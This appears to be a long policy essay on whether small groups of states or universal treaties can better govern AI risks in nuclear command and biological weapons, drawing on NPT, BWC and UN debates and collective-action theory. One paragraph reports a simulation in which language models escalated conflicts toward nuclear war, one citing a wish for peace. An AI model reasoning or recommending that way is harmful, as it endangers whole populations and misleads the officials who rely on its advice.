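# Small groups of states and the nuclear and biological risks of AI

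## What AI changes in nuclear and biological risk, and where global treaties have stalled

Armed forces are considering AI for the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and advise leaders how to respond, where a mistake could start a war. In biology, the worry is that an AI model might help someone make a weapon they could not have made alone. Two treaties open to every state govern these weapons, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972. Neither contains a rule on AI, and their members have not managed to add one. Meanwhile, pairs and small groups of governments have tried narrower steps, including promises to keep humans in control of nuclear use, incident hotlines, shared testing of AI models and coordinated export controls.

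This approach is usually called minilateralism. A minilateral arrangement is an agreement or standing forum among a small number of states, sometimes only two, chosen because they matter most to a problem. The alternative is a universal treaty, a legally binding agreement that any state may join. Many minilateral arrangements are political commitments, meaning public promises by governments without legal force. Others are legally binding, such as the treaties through which Washington and Moscow limited their arsenals for decades.

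What a small group of states can achieve depends largely on its members. A rival group brings adversaries together, such as the United States, China and Russia. A like-minded group consists of allies or governments with a shared policy outlook, such as the G7. Rivals can reduce the danger directly because their weapons threaten each other, but they find it hard to agree. Allies agree more easily, but their agreements don't bind their adversaries. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, or P5) form a rival group that contains a like-minded group of three Western states.

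### AI in the nuclear chain of command

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people and systems that detect an attack, advise leaders, and carry and execute orders. It has six steps: sensing and warning, assessing, drawing up options, deciding, transmitting the order, and executing it. Governments keep most of the details secret. Alice Saltini's chapter in the compendium *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fuller public accounts. Saltini found that even the United States, the most open of the five, had published nothing official that tied AI specifically to its nuclear forces. Outsiders therefore rely partly on guesses based on the technology's known weaknesses and what each step requires.

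During the Cold War, states already used rule-based programs, which follow instructions a person wrote in advance, to plan the logistics of nuclear launch orders and to guide missiles. Early-warning systems were also partly automated. Such programs work well on inputs their programmers foresaw and badly on others. Deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data and handles much messier inputs. But it can assign high confidence to wrong outputs, and developers often cannot trace how a model produced a given output.

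The first step is sensing and warning, in which satellites and radars detect launches. AI could sort the growing volume of sensor data, check possible launches before anyone alerts a leader, and identify launch preparations in satellite images. But a vision model can detect an object that is not there and mistake a harmless signal for a missile, which could cause a false warning. It can also miss a real missile. An adversary who knows that a model is monitoring for launches has a reason to feed it misleading data.

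The next step is assessment, in which officers judge whether the warning is real and what kind of attack it describes. AI could combine data from many sensors and help officers tell one type of attack from another. But officers may trust its output too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, and it gets worse when officers cannot see the grounds for the report and have little time to look for them. Saltini also points to the opposite error, too little trust, which would lead an officer to dismiss a correct warning. Either error can skew a decision even when the AI has worked perfectly. Assessment is also meant to catch the sensors' mistakes, and it would miss some of them if states used models with the same blind spot for this step and the previous one.

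Staff then draw up options for the leader. AI is attractive for this because it can compare many courses of action quickly. Saltini cites a simulation from early 2024 in which five language models tended to escalate a conflict. One gave "I just want to have peace in the world" as its reason for moving towards nuclear war. This is weak evidence about a purpose-built military system, because the researchers tested the models as their developers had released them, the models are now old, and further training might remove the tendency. But it does illustrate how a commander could receive a recommendation based on reasoning that nobody on the staff would accept.

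Several nuclear-armed states have promised that a human will take the fourth step, the decision to use the weapons. Even if they keep that promise, AI in the first three steps shapes what that person sees and how long they have to think. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which drew on workshops with over 300 participants, warns that AI may shorten the time available for a response. Saltini adds that if machines work faster than people can follow, operators may end up only observing decisions that the software has in effect made. But faster processing of a warning could also give a leader more time to deliberate. Whether it does will depend on what governments do with the time they save, and on whether each believes its rival will use that time to strike sooner.

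Researchers have published much less on transmission, the step in which the order travels to the crews. The obvious threat here is cyber interference, because AI systems have vulnerabilities that older equipment lacks, and Saltini judges current defences inadequate. If AI helped to run the communications networks, an intruder might block or corrupt a message. Even the suspicion of interference could be harmful, because a leader who doubts that an order will get through later has a reason to send it now. AI probably changes the final step, execution, the least, since software has guided missiles for decades. But nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, so execution makes any earlier error irreversible.

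Not every use of AI in NC3 is dangerous. A narrow tool checked by an independent system could make warning more reliable, and tools for training staff carry little risk. Saltini proposes judging each use by the model's technical properties, its place in or near the chain, and the degree of human control and redundancy around it. Saltini's overriding test is that a failure of the AI should never be enough to cause a catastrophe. Systems near the chain matter because software used in conventional intelligence can feed false information into nuclear decisions without being part of NC3. AI that works well can also increase the danger. If one side becomes much better at finding the other's forces, the other may try to deceive or disrupt the systems used to find them, or may change its doctrine.

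Only nine states operate such a chain: the P5, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. This is one reason small groups of states look like a plausible way to address nuclear risk, but it does not apply to biological risk.

### AI and the search for a biological weapon

*Converging Risks* treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. In nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), AI is mainly a vulnerability in a state's own systems, while in biology it is mainly a threat because it may increase the number of people able to do serious harm.

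AI could increase biological risk in two broad ways. General-purpose chat models can gather scattered scientific knowledge and explain it to people without the training to find or read it, which increases the number who might try to cause harm. Specialised design tools, which biologists use to predict and alter the properties of molecules and organisms, could help experts attempt to make something more damaging than anything found in nature. Legitimate researchers want these same capabilities, so a government cannot simply ban them.

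How much difference AI makes is in dispute. In the biological chapter of the compendium by Reinhold and colleagues, Filippa Lentzos called the risk from language models hypothetical as of January 2025. She argues mainly from a comparison with nuclear weapons, where the hard part comes at the start, in obtaining the fissile material. Biological material is easier to get, and the difficulty comes later, in working with living organisms that change and behave unpredictably. That takes skill acquired through long trial and error, and Lentzos points out that if it were easy, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded. A pathogen alone is also not a weapon, because the harm depends on delivery and circumstances too.

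Part of Lentzos's assessment is now dated. In August 2026 the chair of the BWC's working group, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, drew delegates' attention to recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie. Designing a virus in a research setting is still far from making a weapon, and Lentzos's point about practical skill holds, but her assessment now depends more heavily on it. How much of that skill AI can replace is unknown. Researchers have begun to measure this as uplift, the extra ability a person gains towards a harmful task by using AI rather than other tools.

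AI is awkward for treaty-makers because the BWC places its obligations on governments, while companies own most of the relevant models. The equipment and know-how are spread across many laboratories and industries with peaceful purposes, and the biological agents occur in nature. An inspector looking for a violation therefore has far less evidence to work with than one counting missile silos.

### One objection is enough

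The members of both treaties negotiate by consensus. A chair proposes a text, which passes without a vote if no delegation objects, so a single state can block one that every other state wants. The result tends to be, as Meyer often says, a solution nobody likes but everyone can live with. Governments accept this rule because their own security is at stake, and few would join a forum in which a majority could impose limits on them.

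If each of the NPT's 191 parties had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a given text, and each decided independently, the chance of all of them accepting it would be 0.99 to the power of 191, or about 15 per cent. For a group of five, it would be about 95 per cent. Real delegations do not decide independently. They follow their allies and regional groups, and objections tend to come from the states with the most at stake. This rough calculation therefore overstates the advantage of small groups, because leaving out 186 states that would have agreed anyway does not help if the objector is one of the five that remain.

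The rule also weakens drafts before anyone objects openly, because a chair who expects an objection to a passage removes it. Both effects were visible at the NPT's most recent review.

### The NPT conferences and the end of New START

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return states with them commit to pursue disarmament. The parties hold a review conference roughly every five years to assess progress and try to agree on further steps. They last agreed on an outcome document in 2010. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without one, as did the conference held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026.

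Saltini wrote in January 2025 that the parties to the NPT had held no significant discussion of AI and nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft of the 2026 outcome document did refer to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, and to measures against risks from emerging technologies, including interference with communications and with command and control. By the fourth revision these references were gone, leaving softer language on crisis communications, contacts between armed forces, voluntary measures against miscalculation, and talks on the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

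The UN account does not name the state that objected to the AI passages. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Tariq Rauf (2026), a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes that only Russia opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and control. His article is an angry polemic for disarmament, but it also criticizes the Western powers, which makes it harder to read the charge against Russia as partisan. If he is right, one state out of 191 removed the conference's only text on AI and nuclear command.

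The conference collapsed over a paragraph stating that Iran must never seek or obtain nuclear weapons, not over AI. Iran refused to be singled out, and the United States, which together with Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, refused to remove the line. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had produced four versions of the text and said that his goal was "to make everyone equally unhappy". He never put the last one forward for adoption. Rauf reports that China had suggested not doing so, and that the decision won praise for sparing any single state from being named as the blocker. The American delegate said he had been ready to join the consensus and accused Iran of holding the treaty's members hostage. He then tried to have the paragraphs on improving the review process adopted as a separate decision. Japan supported him, but the attempt failed because Russia and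 China did not.

Even if Russia had accepted the passages on human control, they would have failed, because a review conference adopts a single package and the dispute over Iran blocked the whole package. The parties will not hold another review conference until 2031, while AI changes within months. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the treaty's legal obligations remain in force whatever happens at a review. The NPT still forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons, but it contains no guidance on what the states that have them may automate.

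New START, the last binding limit on American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and the two governments did not agree on a successor. Rauf notes that, for the first time since 1972, no agreed ceilings, inspections or data exchanges cover the two countries' roughly 10,000 warheads, about 90 per cent of the world's total. The first draft in New York had mentioned a successor to New START, but later versions left that out too.

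The end of New START matters to the argument about small groups because the treaty was itself a small-group agreement. It had two parties, a single subject and no paragraph on Iran, yet it still lapsed. Advocates of minilateral steps can fairly reply that New START and the treaties before it limited arsenals for decades, which no review conference has done. But its lapse rules out the simplest version of their case, that the number of states involved is the only problem.

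### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC bans a whole class of weapons, and its members agree that the ban covers biological agents of any origin, natural or artificial, so it includes agents designed with AI. But the treaty lacks a way to check compliance. Its text does not mention "verification", and it has no inspectorate. In the 1990s the parties began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks stopped in 2001 and about 21 years of deadlock followed.

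The 2022 review conference broke the deadlock by creating a working group, with four years to make recommendations on seven topics, including verification, scientific developments and help for poorer members. A United Nations (2026) transcript shows that the group's mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures". Progress has been slow. The seventh session, in December 2025, ended without adopting the planned final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). An extra session in February 2026 made modest progress, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

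The most recent session, the ninth, met in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. By the end, delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They settled much of the text on a new body to review science and technology, which would report to members every year. This body is the part most relevant to AI, because the convention's members meet in full review only every five years and have no regular way to take stock of new capabilities.

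The percentage is less reassuring than it sounds because diplomats agree to each paragraph on the assumption that the whole will pass. If it does not, nobody has to stand by the parts. On the opening day, several delegations declined to confirm in the formal meeting what they had accepted in informal talks, which openly annoyed Meyer. The remaining few per cent also contain the oldest disputes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out transfer controls. Some members want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful use, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might contribute to a weapon. Delegates also disagree about whether the new bodies should themselves work by consensus.

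Under the consensus rule, different countries block agreement on different subjects. According to the daily reports, Iran and Russia are the two delegations that have raised objections in recent sessions, while the great majority broadly support the draft. But in August the United States questioned wording on legally binding verification, resisted accepting money from donors that are not parties to the treaty, such as the European Union, and was alone in opposing a compromise on how to choose scientific experts.

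The group has five working days left. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the group's tenth session for 7 to 11 December 2026, after which its mandate ends, ahead of the 2027 review conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates that he was optimistic but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie has heard individual delegates wonder aloud about moving the work to another forum. Success would be worthwhile but limited, because the draft provides only for a further working group to discuss verification, not for an inspectorate.

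Guthrie observes that biological weapons did not spread as many commentators had feared, and he gives the BWC a major part of the credit. Its ban seems to have worked as a norm among governments. But AI makes it harder for the convention to keep up with science and to find out who is cheating, both of which it already does poorly.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, ended similarly on 21 November 2026. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rule book. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that, after a week in Geneva, governments agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, with no commitment to binding rules. Campaigners said that most countries wanted a treaty, and they blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The same Frederico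 Meyer was the ambassador of Brazil, one of the seven sponsors, and he said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

This record can be read in two ways, with opposite implications for whether a small group of states would do better. On one reading, the universal forums fail because they are large and tie every subject to every other, so a dispute over Iran can block agreement on a sentence about human control. A few states negotiating on a single subject would avoid that problem. On the other reading, which is Rauf's for the NPT, the states that own the weapons lack the political will. Those same states would make up any rival group, and Russia would still object to the AI passages there. Biology adds another difficulty, because the states that agree may not be the ones where the danger arises.

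## The case for starting with a few states

The idea that a few states can succeed where many fail predates worries about AI. The political scientist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992, and the journalist Moisés Naím later popularized it, as *New Multilateralism* (2021) recounts. Most of the debate since then has been about trade, climate change and military interventions, so applying the arguments to nuclear command and biology takes some care.

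*Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (Kahler 1992) describes the approach that advocates of small groups were reacting against. After 1945 the United States favoured institutions with low barriers to entry, which let poorer and weaker countries join. It opposed bilateral deals because it believed they gave the powerful more leverage over the weak and made conflict more likely. Anyone who now recommends small groups has to explain why those concerns matter less than the deadlock in large ones.

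### The smallest number with the largest effect

Naím's 2009 article *Minilateralism* based its case for small groups on the failures of global negotiations. The last successful global trade deal dated from 1994, when 123 countries agreed to create the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the last significant agreement on nuclear proliferation from 1995, when 185 countries extended the NPT. Naím proposed that governments stop trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree and instead bring together the smallest number that would have the largest possible impact on a given problem, which he called the "magic number". For climate change he put it at about 20, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions. For nuclear proliferation he put it at 21, enough to include every state with nuclear weapons and several other powers with a stake.

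Taken literally, this definition requires every state, because each extra state adds some impact. When Naím restated the idea for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), he asked only for enough countries to make a major change, and gave the 10 largest polluters as an example. This version is more workable, but it shows that the magic number depends on a judgement about how much impact is enough.

AI in nuclear command seems to suit this approach unusually well. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and an agreement among Russia, the United States and China would cover all three great-power rivals and the great majority of warheads. The other 180 or so countries have no nuclear weapons, so they do not need to sign a rule about who may order a launch.

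The most capable AI models also come from few places, mainly the United States and China. An essay in theglobal.blog's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) describes the middle powers and most of the developing world as unlikely ever to host a frontier lab, a company at the leading edge of AI development. The essay makes this long-range prediction only in passing, but it fits where the leading models are made today. Chatham House's *Breaking the Deadlock* (2026) adds that private companies control most of the data on what AI can do and how it has failed. Governments can much more easily compel companies on their own territory to share that data than companies abroad, so it would be hard to leave out the few governments that host them.

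Naím expected excluded countries to call his approach undemocratic. He answered that any country willing to accept the rules should be free to join later. So he was recommending a small group as a way to start, and he expected broader agreements to build on it.

Richard Haass, an American foreign-policy scholar, had reached a similar view in the 1990s when writing about military coalitions. His *Foreign Policy by Posse* recommended groups of states that form for a narrow task and usually disband afterwards. His model was the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. The Gulf had no standing security organisation, the UN lacked the capability and the job was too big for the United States alone, so Washington assembled a group whose members gave what they could, whether troops, money or only a supporting vote.

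Haass's other example, supplier groups, is closer to AI. These are coalitions of states that agree not to sell certain countries the technology for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes. A state belongs in one if it could supply the technology and is willing to give up the sales. Haass compared these groups to cartels because their effectiveness depends on their reach. A buyer can turn to any non-member that is able and willing to sell.

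Soon after the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009 failed to produce a binding accord, Haass turned the two conditions into a slogan, "coalitions of the willing and relevant", in *The Case for Messy Multilateralism*, which Gulf News reprinted from the *Financial Times*. He also recommended that governments promise to carry out agreed measures as best they can where parliaments would reject a treaty. He conceded that such arrangements are less inclusive, less comprehensive and less predictable than formal global accords, but defended them mainly because governments can conclude them.

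That defence is weakest where the relevant states are unwilling. In the earlier essay, Haass observed that international bodies are often no stronger than their most stubborn member with a veto, and this also applies to a small group that works by consensus.

### Why small groups find it easier to cooperate

Economists offer a more general reason to expect more from a small group. The standard account is Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which is about collective goods, benefits that everyone in a group receives whether or not they contributed. Ostrom, in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, quotes its central claim that self-interested individuals will not act in their common interest unless the group is "quite small" or something forces or induces them to. A reliable Russian early-warning system is a collective good because it makes every country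 safer and nobody can withhold that benefit from countries that contributed nothing.

Olson considers a good that is worth V to a whole group and costs C, where one member receives a fraction F of the benefit. That member would gain by paying the entire cost if F times V is greater than C. In a group of two equal members, F is a half, so either would pay alone if the good were worth more than twice its cost. In a group of 191 equal members, the good would have to be worth more than 191 times its cost.

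Olson concluded that even small groups provide less of a collective good than would be best for them, because nobody wants to add more once the member with the most to gain has provided as much as it wants. That member also bears a disproportionate share of the burden. A group with one dominant member is therefore more likely to get something done than a group of equals, which fits Haass's observation that his coalitions were usually American-led.

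Parties also understand each other better when there are few of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's example of two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow they own in common. Each can easily tell what the other is thinking, and each sees that the whole project will end if he doesn't do his part. A thousand neighbours could hardly agree on a plan, and each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

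Two states have one relationship to manage, nine have 36, and the 191 parties to the NPT have 18,145. Diplomats reduce the last figure by negotiating in blocs, but the difference is still large. Hume's other condition, that the parties can easily know each other's minds, is harder to meet because nuclear rivals keep their command systems secret. Two rivals may therefore understand each other less well than a dozen allies do.

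### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose that restraint means keeping AI out of some part of nuclear command. A state that shows restraint loses 4 units, perhaps in speed or military advantage, and gives every member of the group, including itself, b units of safety. If k states show restraint, each receives k times b units and loses 4, so the group gains only if k times b is greater than 4.

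| Value of b | Smallest group that gains | Each member's net gain if all comply | Net gain of a lone cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 states | 5 − 4 = 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 states | 6 − 4 = 2 | 3 |

When b is 1, four states only break even and five are needed for a gain, but two are enough when b is 3. The value of b is high when states threaten each other directly, because each is then much safer if the other is careful. If b were above 4, a state would restrain itself without any agreement, as Olson's single member would.

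The last column shows the difficulty. A member that cheats saves the 4 units and loses only the b units its own restraint would have given it. In a single round, a member therefore gains by cheating whenever b is less than 4, however small the group. With two states and b at 3, a state that cheats alone gets 3 instead of 2 and leaves its partner with a loss of 1. Both can work this out, so both cheat and get nothing, although each could have had 2. Reducing the number of members does not change this calculation, but repeated dealings and the prospect of punishment can.

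Each member matters more in a smaller group. If one of five states cheats when b is 1, the other four gain nothing and have no reason to continue. A potential cheat can see this in advance, just as Hume's neighbours could. In a group of nine, the eight honest members would still gain 4 each and might put up with the offender. Members of the group of five therefore have a clearer warning against cheating, but their group is also more fragile, because it ends if any of them leaves.

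Nine compliant states would gain 5 units each when b is 1, while a group of five would gain only 1 unit each, so a small group is not better in itself. Its advantage is that the five can begin without waiting for the other four. But if outsiders receive the same safety benefit, they gain 5 units without contributing, while members gain only 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members of such a subgroup cannot punish free riders by stopping their own efforts without also harming themselves. Outsiders may therefore be content not to join.

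### Depth against breadth

Another argument for starting small is that agreements which begin with few members tend to become deeper, meaning that they demand more cooperation, than agreements which begin with many (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, 1998). Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates this reasoning with eleven states that pollute the same body of water. The states that join vote on a single pollution limit for all members, and the member whose preferred limit is in the middle gets its way. If all eleven join, that is the state with the sixth-strictest preference. If only the five strictest join, it is the state with the third-strictest, so the limit is tighter. This reasoning implies that the keenest states should write the rules and admit others as they become willing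 to accept them.

The effect should be stronger under consensus, because the limit then has to be acceptable to the eleventh state. But in the model, a smaller group helps only if it leaves out the state at the far end of the line. Rauf's account of the 2026 NPT review suggests that, on human control, this state is Russia. If so, a rule made without Russia would not cover Russian weapons.

Gilligan himself concludes that the trade-off comes from assuming a single limit for all members. If members may accept different obligations, a reluctant state can join and promise little without lowering what anyone else has promised, and excluding it only loses the little it would have done. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals, did not hold all its members to the same level. It took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community as members. Together they accounted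 for 82 per cent of world consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals concerned.

Climate diplomacy is a larger, more recent example of why it is risky to assume that a universal forum will stay deadlocked. Falkner (2015) describes how many analysts called for small groups, including one of "Climate Great Powers", because they expected little from that year's Paris conference. Nearly every state then adopted the Paris Agreement, which let each government set its own target, though critics doubt that the targets are ambitious enough.

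Whether the trade-off applies to AI depends on the rule. A promise that a human will decide on any use of nuclear weapons is a single standard that states cannot accept in part, so a reluctant participant can weaken the text for everyone. Governments could more easily differ in how many AI models they test or how much they disclose about incidents. For such measures, Gilligan's argument favours inviting every state that matters to the problem.

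Gilligan does not recommend inviting states that have no bearing on the problem. His example is a treaty to clean up the Black Sea, where there is no reason to include distant countries. He and Naím disagree less than it seems, since both would start by asking which states are relevant. Gilligan objects only to leaving out relevant states because they are less committed.

Some evidence suggests that agreements weaken as they add members, even if having many members at the start did no harm. Bearce and Eldredge argue in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the WTO, became less effective at promoting trade between members as their membership grew. They tested this with gravity models, a standard way to estimate how much two countries will trade. It is hard to know how far the finding applies to weapons. A state can set a different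 tariff for each partner, but, as Gilligan notes, it has only one stockpile of biological weapons, so its restraint benefits members and outsiders alike.

The states that matter can also change after a group forms. Kahler notes that in 1989 only 14 developing countries had joined the Montreal Protocol, which threatened the agreement because some countries outside it could become large consumers of the chemicals it controlled. A group of the states that host leading AI developers today would run the same risk if leading developers appeared elsewhere.

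### Rivals or allies

Haass's slogan calls for partners that are both willing and relevant. In nuclear affairs few states are both, because those most relevant to the danger are rivals and the most willing partners are usually allies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Four Contending U.S. Approaches to Multilateralism* (2023) accordingly treats basic rules among great powers and solidarity among democracies as separate strategies, alongside the UN and flexible coalitions, and predicts that the United States will keep using all four.

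The case for a group of rivals is that its members can cause the harm. In the terms of the worked example, b is high and two states may be enough. But each state may also lose a lot by holding back. A government that slows down its own warning system while its adversary secretly speeds up is left less secure. Fear of that outcome can prevent an agreement even when both sides would be safer with one.

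Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, gives a further reason for doubt, arguing that the leaders of China, Russia and the United States have concentrated foreign policy in their own hands and surrounded themselves with loyalists. As a result, their international commitments are less credible because few people at home can hold them to a promise, and they are more likely to misjudge each other because their advisers tell them what they want to hear. The same concentration of power might let two leaders strike a deal quickly, but the deal would then depend on both of them continuing to want it.

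A like-minded group can act quickly. Ishmael (2025) describes coalitions built on shared norms and practical aims, without a formal global structure or a dominant leader. Allies that already exchange intelligence can agree on definitions and test methods without first settling whether they trust each other. Suppose this reduces what a state gives up through restraint in the example from 4 units to 1. Three allies would then gain even if b were only 0.4, since three times 0.4 is 1.2, which is more than 1.

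Allies can realistically expect only a small gain from agreeing on rules for AI in nuclear command, because France, for example, has little reason to fear a British launch. They can still show that a rule is workable and have a text ready for rivals to consider. The case for starting with allies is stronger in biology, where the immediate danger may come from a private person using a company's model. Governments can require safeguards from the developers they host, whatever their relations with each other, although a group of allies would still leave out China.

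### When safety depends on the least careful state

The first example measured only the gains to members. But an accidental nuclear war would harm everyone, whichever state began it, so the danger that remains outside the group also matters. In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. The next example, also with invented figures, shows how much a small group can achieve.

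Suppose that each of the nine nuclear-armed states has a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear accident in any year, and that the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6 per cent. If three of the states halve their risk, the total falls to about 7.3 per cent. If all nine do so, it falls to about 4.4 per cent. The three states thus achieve about a third of the reduction that all nine would. Even if those three eliminated their risk, the chance of an accident among the other six would be about 5.9 per cent.

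Real risks are unlikely to be equal. The right-hand column below is based on a hypothetical case in which three states have a yearly risk of 2.5 per cent each and the other six have 0.25 per cent each.

| Who halves their risk | Total yearly risk, nine equal states | Total yearly risk, unequal states |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8.6% | 8.7% |
| Three states | 7.3% | 5.1% if they are the three riskiest, 8.4% if they are three of the safer ones |
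| All nine | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When states pose unequal risks, an agreement among the three riskiest delivers more than four-fifths of the possible improvement, while one among three low-risk states does almost nothing. A group of careful allies could easily be low-risk already, since the states most willing to promise caution may be those that already practise it.

The assumption that states' risks are independent also matters, because a false alarm in one country could lead its rival to raise its own alert level, making an accident there more likely. An agreement between the two could therefore reduce the danger by more than their separate risks suggest. AI could also link the risks of states that are not rivals if they relied on similar models with the same hidden fault.

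Naím's method would pick the founding members by their share of the problem, most obviously measured by number of warheads. That number indicates how much destruction a state could cause, but not how likely it is to make a mistake. Although India and Pakistan have small arsenals, missiles fired between them would arrive within minutes, leaving very little time to recognise a false alarm. An agreement between Russia and the United States would cover about 90 per cent of the warheads, but outsiders cannot estimate its share of the accident risk because none of the nine nuclear-armed states publishes enough about its command system.

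## The cases against relying on a few states

Two positions compete with the case for small groups. Universalists object that a small group leaves out too many states. They hold that rules on AI in nuclear command and biology should come from all states, because all of them would live with the consequences. Advocates of national action want governments to make their own systems safer without waiting for one another, because they think waiting for even one partner can delay this by years.

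### The states that gave up nuclear weapons

The case for involving all states starts with who would suffer from nuclear war. In March 2026, twelve governments, including Japan, Mexico, Nigeria and Poland, wrote in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) that preventing nuclear war is in the interest of every party to the NPT. They also warned that no country or international body could cope with the suffering after a nuclear explosion in a populated area, and that probably none ever will be able to.

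Most countries have also given up the right to acquire nuclear weapons by joining the NPT. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, a disarmament campaign's newsletter on the UN debates of 2025, reports that one delegate called it "unjustifiable" that this majority would bear the catastrophic consequences of nuclear use. Mozambique told the UN First Committee that most of today's safeguards "predate the age of algorithmic warfare". Governments choose the software for their command systems in secret, so the countries exposed to the risk don't learn whether it has increased.

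This is partly an argument about fairness, but a small group can also agree on too little restraint, without any cheating or miscalculation, because its members count only the losses that matter to the group. In the worked example above, a state lost 4 units by showing restraint. Suppose that one state's restraint is worth 1.5 units to itself, 1.5 to its rival and 3 to the rest of the world. Two rivals negotiating alone will weigh a benefit of 3 units against a loss of 4, and will leave AI in their warning systems. If they also counted the benefit to outsiders, the total would be 6 and restraint would be worthwhile. Giving outsiders a seat in the negotiations would not change the rivals' own gains and losses from restraint, but it would let outsiders offer or withhold something in return, such as trade or diplomatic support.

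Universalists also argue that rules made by powerful states lack legitimacy, meaning that others have no reason to accept those states' right to make them. How much this matters depends on whom the rule restrains. A promise by the United States and China to keep humans in charge of their nuclear weapons imposes nothing on Nigeria, which has little reason to resent it even if it would have preferred a stronger one. The objection is much stronger when a few governments decide what everyone else may buy, download or study. Such decisions are common in biology, because the same equipment and models can be used for both medicine and weapons.

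In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) set out seven principles drawn up after a conference in California with more than 100 participants from academia, government, civil society and the AI industry. Under the sixth, governance must be globally inclusive. International work should be aligned with the NPT and the BWC, and should spread the benefits of AI without widening gaps in security or development. The most practical part is that governments that limit access to dangerous capabilities should also try to reduce the incentives to acquire them. But the principles have no official standing. The conference's five-member secretariat adopted them, and no state has to follow them.

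Even promises that place no burden on outsiders can worry them, because the nuclear powers owe the NPT's other members progress towards disarmament and might offer safer command systems instead. The twelve governments therefore insisted that measures to reduce nuclear risk are "in no way a substitute for nuclear disarmament". Advocates of small groups see a narrow promise as a first step, but a state that has waited for disarmament since 1970 may see it as an excuse to go no further.

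### What the Stockholm Initiative asked for

Fourteen states without nuclear weapons, including Sweden, Germany, Japan, Ethiopia, Jordan and Kazakhstan, made more detailed requests through the Stockholm Initiative. Its paper *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025), submitted to an NPT preparatory meeting that April, asked the nuclear-weapon states to commit, or recommit, to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also asked them to promise not to attack or interfere with each other's command systems. This second request matters for AI because false data could mislead a warning model without damaging anything.

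The remaining requests concern openness. The fourteen wanted all parties to the NPT, especially the nuclear-weapon states, to report regularly on what they are doing about the risks of emerging technologies. They also encouraged independent reviews of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems, and discussion of those reviews with states that have no nuclear weapons. Those states would have regular opportunities to ask about the rules for nuclear command, though they would not write them.

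The fourteen are themselves a small group, and they wanted the nuclear powers to work out a common understanding through the P5 process, the five powers' own forum. But their approach is universalist because they took their proposals to a conference of all the treaty's members and asked the five to be accountable to it. This gave the proposals a wide audience but also subjected them to the consensus rule, under which the 2026 review reached no agreement.

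### The General Assembly's resolution

The UN General Assembly avoids that obstacle because its 193 members can adopt a resolution by vote and none has a veto. In 2025, Mexico proposed a draft resolution there on AI in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23.

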